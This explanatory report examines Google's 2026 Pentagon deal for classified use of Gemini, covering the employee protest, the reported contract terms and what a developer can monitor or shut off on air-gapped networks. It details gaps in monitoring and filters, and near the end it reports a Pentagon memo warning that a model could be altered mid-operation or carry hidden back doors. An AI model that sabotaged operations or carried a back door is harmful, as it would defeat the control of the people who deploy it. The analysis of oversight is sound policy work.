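# Can AI developers oversee their models on classified networks? The Google–Pentagon case

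## The agreement, the protest and what makes a safeguard enforceable

Gemini is Google's family of large language models, AI systems that answer written requests with text, computer code or analysis. On 27 April 2026 Google signed an agreement that lets the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use Gemini for classified work. According to press accounts, the Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". On the same day more than 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse such work, warning that harmful uses could occur without Google knowing about them or being able to stop them.

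A developer that sells access to an AI model over the internet generally runs the model on computers it controls. It can log requests, screen them with software and close the accounts of customers who break its rules. The developer may lose some or all of these abilities on a classified network, a government computer network for secret information that only people with security clearance may use. How much it loses depends on engineering and on contract terms, and Google's contract is not public.

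### From Project Maven to classified networks

Google faced a similar dispute in 2018, when it was the Pentagon's partner on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the military's targeting work. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition, several resigned, and Google chose not to renew the contract. The company then adopted AI principles that included a pledge to stay out of weapons work and out of any surveillance that breached international norms. Palantir, a defence software company, now sells Maven, and the US military has used it to select targets in the war with Iran, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

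In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public website. Its first large AI agreement with the Pentagon after that was one of four awards that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced on 14 July 2025. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received an award with a ceiling of $200 million. The Pentagon initially committed only $1,999,998 to Google, according to HigherGov's procurement database entry *HQ08832590013*. Google's award was an "other transaction agreement", which lets the Pentagon pay for prototypes outside most ordinary procurement rules.

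The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the four companies' contract papers, which cover prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". Under the contracts, the Pentagon could also brief the companies on its operational missions, and Google was to brief the Pentagon on adversaries' AI tactics and lead seminars on responsible AI.

Gemini reached most military staff through a separate, unclassified route. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported that Google's products were the first to go live there, though Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, puts Gemini's arrival somewhat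 after the launch. The portal started with 80,000 users. By July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon sought to extend its agreements to classified networks, on terms that would allow all lawful uses. Anthropic insisted on contractual bans on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a vendor endangers national security, which bars the vendor from defence work. OpenAI and xAI signed. Google was still negotiating when The Information, a technology news outlet, reported on the talks. One of its sources said Google had proposed language to prevent domestic mass surveillance, as well as autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight and control.

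The employees' letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, became public on Monday 27 April. Its signatories came from Google DeepMind (the company's AI research lab), Google Cloud and other divisions, and included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed the agreement anyway. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who put the signing at 4 p.m. that day. If that means Washington time, Google signed about four hours after Bloomberg published its story on the letter, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

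On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Two months later Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had provided "virtually no details" about the contracts.

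Opposition inside Google continued but did not change the company's position. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had reached around a thousand signatures by early May, and that many staff still did not know about the deal, because Google had never clearly told them about the talks or the signing. Management's closest thing to a reply was an internal memo on military partnerships, which did not explicitly mention the agreement. Collins (2026) reported in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* that a Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts in June. Two researchers' departures drew renewed attention to the agreements in October, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*.

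Meanwhile, the Pentagon was moving its classified work to other suppliers. In September, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work on Anthropic's models had shifted to other companies' models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him praising OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in Maven. He described no classified use of Gemini in those remarks, so Google's agreement is better documented than anything the military has done under it.

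### What the public knows about the contract

Four reported terms of the agreement matter most. The lawful-use clause sets out what the Pentagon may do with the models, and usage limits set out what the models may not be used for. A third term concerns safety filters, the software around a model that screens requests and answers. These filters are separate from refusal, which is a model's own trained tendency to decline some requests. The fourth term, a no-veto clause, concerns Google's say over government decisions.

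Nearly everything known about the agreement's wording comes from a report The Information published on 28 April, citing one person familiar with the matter. Reuters relayed the terms in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post but said it could not verify them. Many later articles quote the same phrases from that report, so they do not independently confirm it.

Other sources provide some support. A Pentagon official confirmed to Bloomberg that there was an agreement, and Google told Bloomberg that it had amended its contract and would provide API access, which lets other software send requests to a model. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a separate source who confirmed the "all lawful use" wording. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote publicly that Google "can't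 veto usage" and had committed to modify its filters at the government's request. He may have known this from inside the company or been reacting to the press report.

| Term | Reported content | Support beyond The Information's one source |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful-use clause | The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" | A source who spoke to Axios; similar wording from the War Department |
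| Usage limits | The system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons (target selection included) or domestic mass surveillance, with the qualifier "without appropriate human oversight and control" | A Google statement of the same general position, which does not quote the contract |
| Filter adjustment | Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks | Turner's post |
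| No-veto clause | Google gets no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making" | Turner's post |

Google's public statements are much less specific. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it supports government agencies "across both classified and non-classified projects". Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, citing The Information, reports that the full details of the contract are classified.

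It is unclear which contract Google amended. The Decoder reports that a spokesperson for Google Public Sector, the company's government sales unit, called the deal an extension of an agreement from November. AFP, writing before the signing, described the proposed deal as extending Google's work on GenAI.mil. The Intercept treats the classified deals as follow-ups to the July 2025 prototype agreements. The first two accounts may describe the same contract, since GenAI.mil opened in December, but no public document confirms this. Which contract it was matters because an amendment normally leaves the rest of the original in force, and the original may contain unreported terms on records, disputes or termination.

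The best documentary evidence so far comes from a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. The Intercept received more than 400 pages through the suit, many heavily redacted, covering the July 2025 agreements and later amendments. One document reflects OpenAI's deployment on classified networks. As of September 2026, the government had not produced the equivalent document for Google, and press reports through early December give no sign that it has since. The Intercept found no section on system oversight in the Google papers it received, whereas OpenAI's February amendment has one. Without Google's classified amendment, that absence is weak evidence about the terms Google accepted in April.

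The released pages also need to be read with care, because a page from the Google file could be a draft even if it isn't labelled as one. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that a government lawyer confirmed that one OpenAI document was the signed version, told reporters hours later to disregard the confirmation, and said days afterwards that it was not the final text. None of the released documents carried a draft label.

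### Classified networks, air gaps and Impact Levels

The Pentagon grades the cloud systems that hold its data by Impact Level, which rises with the data's sensitivity. Impact Level 5 is the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data, and the models on GenAI.mil are cleared for it, as Vincent explains. The agreements announced in May concern the levels above 5. Impact Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. The Pentagon's public guidance on cloud security has traditionally stopped at Level 6, but officials and vendors generally use "Impact Level 7" for Top Secret systems. Work on classified networks can include mission planning and weapons targeting.

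Some classified networks are also air-gapped, meaning they are physically or logically cut off from the public internet. Someone has to load a copy of the model's files and any filters onto servers inside such a network, and later updates have to come in the same way. Requests and answers stay on the network, so nothing reaches the vendor unless a person carries it out or the government releases it.

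"Classified" and "air-gapped" are different properties, and neither determines what a developer can see. A classified network may have controlled links to other systems, and a vendor's employee with the right clearance may work inside an air-gapped one. Google's mention of API access doesn't establish what it can see either, because an API can run entirely within a closed network. Vincent notes that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between Pentagon workspaces, so GenAI.mil is not a reliable guide to the classified systems.

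### When a safeguard is enforceable

Contract wording alone does not restrain anyone. A limit on a model's use counts as an enforceable safeguard only if the answer to each of three questions is yes.

First, can someone other than the user detect a breach? The user here is the Pentagon, including the commands and offices that operate the model. Google, a court, a congressional committee or an outside auditor would count as someone else. An inspector general, who investigates misconduct from within a department, is a borderline case because the office belongs to the Pentagon but is separate from the units it investigates. Detection depends on visibility, which for a developer means being able to learn what people ask its model to do and what the model produces.

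Second, can that person show that the use is a breach? This requires a rule specific enough to judge the use against, someone with the authority to decide whether the user broke it, and evidence that the decision-maker is allowed to examine. A person who finds a violation in classified records may still be unable to show them to anyone who could act.

Third, can anyone stop the breach or obtain a remedy? A developer might do so through technical control, meaning its ability to prevent, change or stop a use of its model. Other routes are legal or political, such as ending the contract, winning damages, getting a court order or having the responsible officials disciplined.

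Ordinary commercial use often passes all three parts. If a business customer uses a model to write fraudulent emails, the developer can find the requests in its logs, point to the rule against fraud and close the account. But if a military analyst used Gemini on a classified network to compile profiles of thousands of Americans, someone outside the analyst's chain of command would have to find out, establish that the contract forbids the profiling and have a way to end it. A leak to a newspaper might expose the profiling without showing that it broke the contract or giving anyone the power to stop it.

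A software filter can block a request before any person notices it, but this protection lasts only as long as the user cannot have the filter changed. Who controls the filter therefore matters to the third question, however well the filter works when the developer installs it.

The test is demanding and arguably ignores how governments mostly work. Soldiers and officials follow many rules that no outside company could enforce, and a limit may shape their conduct even if Google can never check it. A limit that fails the test may therefore still do some good, and its failure is not evidence that the Pentagon has misused Gemini. But with such a limit, Google and the public depend on the Pentagon's own restraint, which is what the employees warned about.

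The answers can also be matters of degree. An auditor who reviews records a year later can detect a breach, but too late to prevent a strike on a wrongly chosen target. A right to cancel the contract may deter violations without helping people already harmed by them.

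## The employees' argument for refusing all classified work

The Google employees who wrote to Pichai in April asked him to keep the company's AI off classified networks entirely, rather than seek a better contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic had never gone that far, and was willing to do classified work as long as the contract ruled out two uses. The employees opposed all classified work because they believed Google would have no way of knowing whether the Pentagon was keeping to any limits it had accepted.

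### The letter and its signatories

Writing as people who build AI, the signatories said their "proximity to this technology" gave them a responsibility to prevent its most dangerous uses, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Google workers urge CEO to refuse classified AI work*. They named lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but said their concern went beyond both. They also warned that the wrong decision would do "irreparable damage" to Google's reputation and business.

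The core of the argument takes up two sentences, which appear in News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, a republished Washington Post story. The "only way to guarantee that Google does not become associated with such harms", the employees wrote, was to reject any classified workloads. Otherwise such uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Set out in steps, the argument is:

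1. Classified work is opaque to Google, so the company cannot see how the Pentagon uses its models there.
2. Google cannot stop a use that it cannot see.
3. The possible uses include grave harms, such as mass surveillance and weapons that kill without human control.
4. Therefore, only refusing all classified work guarantees that Google is not associated with those harms.

Before the list of signatories grew to about a thousand, the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* put the number at more than 560, The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* at more than 580, and AFP at more than 600. According to The Next Web, two-thirds of the early signatories agreed to be named, and the rest stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. Besides refusal, the letter demanded full disclosure of Google's current Pentagon contracts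 and a standing ethics board that would include employees, Quartz (2026) reports.

In a statement to the press, an organiser whom AFP did not name called classified workloads "by definition opaque" and gave the profiling of individuals and the targeting of innocent civilians as examples of what could happen out of public view. The organisers considered the limits that Google had proposed unenforceable, because Pentagon policy prohibits outside entities from imposing controls on its AI systems. A second organiser said that Google must reject classified work "entirely for now", so the employees were objecting to it under present conditions and not ruling it out forever.

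### What the premises would establish

Whether Google can see how its models are used on classified networks is a technical question. If it can't, and the other premises are also true, the employees are right that accepting classified work means giving up any guarantee that the models won't be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

But refusing classified work, though necessary for the guarantee, would not be enough to provide it. Google already supplies Gemini to the Pentagon's unclassified portal, where an official could use it to compile profiles of Americans from commercially available data.

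Getting from "only refusal guarantees this" to "Google should refuse" also requires the premise that the guarantee is worth what would be lost by refusing. Few suppliers could offer such a guarantee. A laptop maker can't see what its customers do with their laptops, but hardly anyone concludes that it should stop selling them. People usually ask how likely and how serious the harm is, what good the product does, and whether a less drastic precaution would reduce the risk.

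The employees can reasonably reply that armed forces use lethal force as part of their ordinary work, and that secrecy hides misuse from the journalists, courts and victims who might otherwise expose it. Those facts justify an unusually high standard for software that could help choose targets or profile people. They are a much weaker reason to refuse to translate documents or plan truck maintenance on a classified network, but the letter's demand covers that work too.

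If Gemini helped to select the target of an unlawful strike, Google would be "associated" with the strike, to use the letter's word, even if the military would otherwise have hit the same building with another company's model. Refusal would not have saved the victims in that case, but the letter's conclusion could still hold because it concerns association. However, the signatories also wrote of a responsibility to *prevent* dangerous uses, and refusal serves that aim only if it makes those uses less likely.

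Google's inability to see how its models are used would excuse it from responsibility for misuse that nobody could have foreseen. It is a much weaker defence when a supplier foresaw the misuse and accepted terms that would keep it from finding out. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who campaigned against the deal, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". Google would also find it harder to plead ignorance because hundreds of employees described the risk in their letter to its chief executive on the day the company signed. An official who ordered an unlawful strike would still bear the main responsibility for it, while Google would be responsible for supplying the tool without a way to check on its use.

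### Google's defence

Google has not publicly answered the argument about knowledge and power. Its case has to be inferred from short statements and from messages to staff by Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet. On the day of the signing, Walker wrote in a routine internal newsletter that Google supported "the consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI". He did not mention a deal, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, and employees learned of it from news stories shared in group chats.

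The next day, Walker defended military work at greater length in a memo obtained by the Financial Times. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments" since its earliest days, and that staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. He pointed to earlier classified projects on cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and veterans' healthcare. He noted that every government can already run open-source AI on its own systems, including for national security. He agreed with employees on the two uses that worried them most, writing that AI was "not appropriate" for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. He said Google would support military uses "in line with the approaches of other major AI labs".

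Walker's examples are a fair point against refusing all classified work, because they show that some of it is plainly useful. But calling a use inappropriate leaves open how Google would discover or end it. Google's reply to the BBC in October, when more staff had resigned, leaves this open too. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the BBC's story, reports that a spokesperson cited a consistent process for reviewing and signing public-sector contracts, which includes compliance with Google's AI principles and acceptable use policy. A review before signing can screen out a bad contract, but the employees were worried about what the Pentagon would do afterwards.

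Google also relies heavily on comparisons with other companies. Walker wrote of a consensus, the company told the Financial Times it was proud to belong to a "broad consortium", and management assured staff that the terms were "industry-standard". Turner responds that Google helped make the terms standard by signing them.

### Would refusal achieve anything?

A stronger objection to the letter, which underlies Google's appeal to the industry, is that the Pentagon would buy a similar model elsewhere. The evidence for this is good, since OpenAI and xAI had already signed and other suppliers soon took over most of Anthropic's classified work. Turner concedes that xAI would still have handed over its AI if Google had held out.

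He replies that refusals can reinforce one another. When Anthropic refused alone, the government could treat it as an outlier, but a second refusal from a company of Google's size might have encouraged others. If Google had shown independence earlier, he suggests, it might even have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. This is speculative, and OpenAI's decision to sign within hours of Anthropic's exclusion counts against it. A DeepMind researcher, speaking anonymously to Nolan, made a more modest argument about precedent. He said that today's language models are too large and slow to run inside a drone, but that contracts that provide general-purpose AI with few constraints will be hard to tighten when more capable systems arrive.

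Another objection is that a democratic state needs good tools to defend itself. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, made this case in an interview that Turner quotes. He said that the world has become more dangerous, that nobody can take the victory of democratic values for granted, and that AI companies therefore need to work with governments. Turner accepts this worldview for the sake of argument but denies that it leads to the contract Google signed, because a company can help a democracy defend itself while declining particular uses.

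That reply works for Turner, who wanted restricted contracts. It helps the letter's signatories less, because a ban on all classified work would also keep Gemini out of missile defence. They could instead argue that the military would lose little. If other vendors can easily replace Gemini, Google's refusal doesn't leave the country undefended, and if they can't, refusal would have prevented some harmful uses. Google can't comfortably argue both that its participation makes no difference and that democracies depend on it.

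Some at Google have argued that a company, or an executive, has more influence from the inside. Hassabis tried and failed to negotiate a semi-independent structure for DeepMind. He later concluded that building trust within Google was more useful, because "you are now at the table" when a safety issue comes up. There is some evidence for his view. In February Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg.

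An ethics review can work that way when the company knows what a project is for, but reviewers have much less to examine when the customer may use a general-purpose model for anything lawful. Turner adds that insiders secured no binding limit in the classified contract. He acknowledges that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, though nobody outside the negotiations can check that.

The most practical alternative to refusal is to negotiate limits. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls restrictions like those Anthropic wanted "entirely ordinary procedure for defense contracts". If so, the employees gave up too early on the limits Google had proposed. But according to an analysis in Lawfare, nobody can tell whether such limits are enforceable without knowing the type of contract. Press reports suggest that the AI deals are other transaction agreements,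 in which the parties must negotiate most safeguards and the dispute process themselves. For the employees, the contract type is secondary, because even a binding clause doesn't solve the problem of detecting a breach.

Asking for limits was also risky, as the Pentagon had shown by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It is unclear whether Google would have faced similar treatment for refusing all classified work.

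### Turner's campaign and his alternative

Turner signed the employees' letter but did not fully agree with it. He writes that refusing all classified contracts was not the right line, but that it was better than no line.

Turner's own campaign began in January with Google's sales to immigration agencies, and turned to the Pentagon in February, when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. In an internal DeepMind channel he urged colleagues to "stand strong with Anthropic", and more than 125 reacted with a heart. He then organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner counts about 250 signatures, while Transformer reports more than 100. In March Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times later reported that the brief had added to some Pentagon officials'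 doubts about relying on Google.

Turner says senior managers told him throughout March that Google's leadership would never accept an "all lawful use" deal. He circulated a memo predicting that it would. Over lunch with Dean on 17 March, he suggested that Dean lead a body to review military contracts, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent his proposal to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. He never received an evaluation from them, and he learned of the signing through a group chat at 11:45 p.m.

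This is one participant's account of mostly private conversations, and Turner warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of them. Transformer also reports the managers' assurances, citing a DeepMind researcher who may have been Turner. Dean left Google in August to found a start-up, and Turner acknowledges that no public information connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

Turner's proposal ran to 25 pages, and he later published a generic version as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It would allow some classified work, subject to two red lines:

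- **Human control over force.** A company's AI could not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless an identifiable person made an independent judgement about each attack. A system that produced recommendations too fast for anyone to evaluate them would fail, even with a human nominally in charge. Defences against incoming missiles would be exempt.
- **No untargeted profiling.** The government could not use the AI to turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of people, unless specific facts had already made them subjects of investigation or they were known parties to an armed conflict. This would include data bought from brokers. For citizens, permanent residents and anyone on US soil, a judge would have to authorise the analysis.

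What a company could sell would depend on how much oversight it kept:

| Where the model runs | What the company can do there | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own cloud | Monitor use, update the filters and suspend service | Any work that respects both red lines |
| Government premises with a connection to the company | The same, with access for the company's cleared staff | Any work that respects both red lines |
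| An air-gapped network | None of these once the model is running | Only work far from targeting and profiling, such as translation, logistics and maintenance |

For air-gapped networks, the company would supply only specialised models on 12-month licences. It would remove other capabilities so thoroughly that restoring them would not be worthwhile. If a government demanded "all lawful use", the company would ask for the legal memoranda supporting the intended uses, and a neutral auditor would check compliance.

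A seven-member review body, with at least four members from AI research, would assess the contracts but could not block them. The company would have to disclose in an annual report to its AI staff how many times executives had overruled the body's findings. The body's only binding power would be over the tools for monitoring and suspension, which nobody could weaken without its approval.

The framework exposes a weak point in the employees' argument, which is that Google can prevent some uses without seeing them. A model that can only translate, for example, is of little help in choosing targets. A connected system would also make some classified use visible. Neither measure is a guarantee. Users might restore capabilities that Google had removed, and executives could overrule the review body if they accepted the embarrassment.

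In practice, though, Turner's position might have had the same result as the letter's. He agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, and under the framework a company must decline any contract whose secrecy prevents the required monitoring. Google would then have declined the April agreement, but could still have offered specialised tools for safer classified work.

### The resignations

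Turner left Google after the signing, saying he could not stay in good conscience. When he published his account in July, he knew of one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director for Android platform security. Collins had reported Mayrhofer's resignation in June. Mayrhofer said management had lost its moral compass and his decision had become "unavoidable".

Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, wrote publicly in April that he felt "incredibly ashamed" of his position, and he resigned in early October. His reason was the closest to the letter's argument of any given by those who left. According to Wang, he told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to control or veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little insight into those uses. He also considered the company's governance too weak for the safe development of superintelligence.

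Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned later that month for broader reasons. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids, and began to question her role when she learned of Project Nimbus, Google's contract with Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after the April deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. She wrote in her resignation letter that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society", an objection that better monitoring of Gemini would not have answered. The BBC also spoke to others who had left DeepMind or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

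The resignations show that some employees held these views strongly enough to give up desirable jobs. They are weak evidence about what Google can see on classified networks, because research staff would not necessarily know what its cleared employees can access. The resignations have not changed Google's position either. A former employee who resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that layoffs have weakened tech workers' influence and that Google has since shut down many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. The Financial Times reported that opponents of the deal regrouped after the signing to demand transparency and better oversight.

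### Which conclusion follows

If the premises hold, Google cannot honestly assure anyone that the Pentagon will keep Gemini out of mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. It can only report what the Pentagon has agreed to and say that it trusts the Pentagon to comply. If these harms are also too serious to leave to trust, Google has a duty to refuse the work. That judgement about the harms is persuasive for targeting and for analysing personal data, where a single hidden misuse could deprive someone of life or liberty, but not for translation or maintenance.

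Gemini is a general-purpose model, so the same copy on a classified network can both translate a cable and rank targets. A company that can't see the requests can't permit one use and forbid the other. The argument therefore supports keeping general-purpose models off classified networks until someone outside the Pentagon can detect and stop the most serious uses. This is close to what the organisers meant by "for now", but it would still allow narrower models that couldn't do much harm even if nobody monitored them.

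## What a developer can see and change once its model is on a classified network

The employees' letter claims that Google can't see how the Pentagon uses Gemini on classified networks, and that it can't stop a use it can't see. Whether this is true depends on who runs the computers and who has permission to inspect them. The best public evidence comes from a competitor, Anthropic, whose Claude models ran on classified networks for more than a year before the Pentagon moved to exclude the company. In the lawsuits that followed, both sides had to tell judges what Anthropic could see and do on those networks.

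### How developers oversee commercial use

A developer that runs its model on computers it controls has several chances to catch misuse:

1. The developer's servers log the request and the answer, along with the account that sent the request.
2. Software screens the text for signs of misuse, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon. It may block the answer or only flag the exchange.
3. Staff review some of the flagged exchanges and may check the account's earlier requests for a pattern.
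4. If the staff find a violation, the developer can warn the customer, restrict the account or close it.
5. The developer uses what it has learned to retrain the model or adjust the screening software. The new version can then replace the old one for every customer who uses the service.

Reviewers need logs to see how the model is being used. If they find a violation and the developer can't close the account, they can only object to it.

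Anthropic applies very different safeguards to its commercial and government models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). For the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and makes users accept a usage policy. National security customers get a separate version, Claude Gov, whose monitoring tool gives each request a risk score but can't block requests or change how the model behaves. Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy still applies as a contractual promise, but Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

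Oversight of commercial customers also has gaps. Screening software misses some misuse, people can spread their requests over several accounts, and some business customers negotiate terms under which the developer doesn't keep their requests. Still, a developer that suspects a commercial customer of breaking the rules usually has some records to check.

### One query in four set-ups

Suppose a military intelligence analyst has phone-location records that the government bought from a data broker. The analyst asks a model to pick out everyone who attended a protest in Ohio and work out where each of them lives. Who can discover or stop this request depends on where the model runs. The table gives the usual answers, though a contract could change most of them.

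| Where the model runs | Who holds the logs | Who may read them | Who can switch the model off or replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's public cloud | The developer | The developer's reviewers, within the limits of its privacy terms | The developer |
| A classified cloud region run by the developer's cleared staff | The developer's cleared staff, inside the classified system | Cleared staff whom the government permits to see them | Cleared staff have the technical means, but may need the government's consent |
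| Another contractor's classified system | The contractor, its cloud provider or the government | Whoever the contractor and the government authorise | The contractor or the government |
| An air-gapped machine on government premises | The government or an operator it appoints | Administrators who hold the right permissions | The government or its operator |

On the public cloud, the analyst's request goes into the developer's logs like any other. Screening software might flag it because the analyst is asking for the home addresses of people at a protest. A reviewer could then read the request, ask the agency for an explanation and suspend the account.

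A classified cloud region is a group of data centres that a cloud company sets aside for secret government work and staffs with employees who hold security clearances. These employees keep the machines running, so they may have access to both the logs and the off switch. But to read the analyst's query, they need an official reason as well as a clearance. This reason is known as a "need to know", and the government decides who has one.

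If a cleared engineer came across the query, they couldn't simply describe it to the company's misuse team, because most of that team would probably lack clearance. Real oversight would require a contract that lets cleared staff look for misuse and gives them someone to report it to. The Intercept found that OpenAI's contract places company engineers alongside military users, but helping people use a system is a different job from checking for misuse.

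Anthropic made Claude available to classified users in late 2024 through another contractor, Palantir, on a platform cleared for information up to Secret, according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*. An analyst would log in to Palantir's software, which would pass the query to a copy of Claude on classified servers, and the query would never reach Anthropic.

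The contractor or the Pentagon could also replace Claude without Anthropic's help. By September 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, was telling reporters that all the Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent). Anthropic could ask Palantir about the analyst's query, but Palantir might not be free to answer.

When a model runs on an air-gapped machine, the queries, the answers and any records of them stay inside a government building. Google sells a product for such machines, and its public documentation gives some idea of who would control the records.

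### Google's air-gapped cloud

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud services that runs in a customer's own data centre. Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped version, which runs without any link to Google, on 27 August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). That was eight months before Google signed the Pentagon agreement. No public document shows that the Pentagon uses this product for the work covered by that agreement, so the product's documentation shows only what Google can offer.

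Google says the product lets customers "host, control, and manage" the infrastructure and services on their own premises without a connection to Google Cloud. Customers can also manage the system's APIs without a connection. A Google datasheet says the product is built "to remain disconnected in perpetuity". The analyst's software could therefore send the protest query to Gemini through an API and receive the answer without any data leaving the building.

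Google's *Audited components* lists Vertex AI, the company's platform for running AI models, among the services that produce audit logs. An audit log typically records actions, such as which account called a service and when, but not necessarily the text of a request. The log might show that the analyst used Gemini at 10:14 on a Tuesday but not that the question was about protesters. In that case, even someone with full access to the log would struggle to recognise the misuse.

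Reading the records requires permission. Google's *Predefined role descriptions* lists a role for viewing backups of the platform's audit logs, which can be given to a customer's platform administrators, who manage an organisation's resources and projects. Another role allows its holder to manage ready-made AI services. On a related product, the air-gapped appliance, users need the right role to use the monitoring and logging tools, and Google recommends giving each person only the access their job requires. These descriptions don't give Google's own staff an automatic right to view the records.

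Google's documents don't rule out its own employees running the system. They divide the people who work with it into infrastructure operators, platform administrators and application operators, and note that every organisation assigns the responsibilities differently. The datasheet also calls the product "fully managed", a phrase that doesn't specify who manages it. If the Pentagon hired cleared Google employees as infrastructure operators, the company would have people on site, much as it would in a classified cloud region. If the Pentagon used its own staff or another contractor, Google might have nobody there.

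Google also can't count on shutting down a system that never has to contact it. It could in principle supply a copy of Gemini with a licence that expires, as Alex Turner's framework would require for air-gapped networks. But expiry would stop translation and logistics work as well as the protest query, and only on the set date. There is no public sign that the Pentagon's agreement includes an expiring licence.

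### Anthropic's account of its own access

The most detailed evidence about a real deployment comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business. In a sworn statement in March 2026, he wrote that the company had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", according to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). The company's lawyers gave a fuller account on 22 April in Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which they filed with the federal appeals court in Washington. It makes four main points about Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems:

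- Anthropic has no direct visibility into how the Pentagon uses the model, and can't operate or read the monitoring tools that run alongside it.
- Its staff can't log in to a Pentagon system to change or disable a running model.
- A deployed model is static, so it doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can't push "undisclosed or unsanctioned changes" to it.
- The company can influence how the model behaves only before the Pentagon puts it into operation.

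This account fits how language models work. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers and the software that runs it. Once someone copies the file onto a closed system, the copy works without help from the company that made it. Answering a question doesn't change the numbers, although the answers can vary with the instructions and documents users supply.

Anthropic had a strong interest in saying all this. The Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk partly because it might sabotage military systems, and the company could weaken that charge by showing that it couldn't do so. The Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) describes the filing this way. However, a false sworn statement would have been risky, since the Pentagon controlled the systems and could have produced evidence against it. The claim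 was also awkward for Anthropic, which had risked its government business to keep two contractual bans and was now telling a court that it couldn't see whether the Pentagon obeyed them.

The Pentagon had the opposite interest, because it needed to show a credible threat to justify the designation. In a memo dated 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the model might contain hidden biases or back doors.

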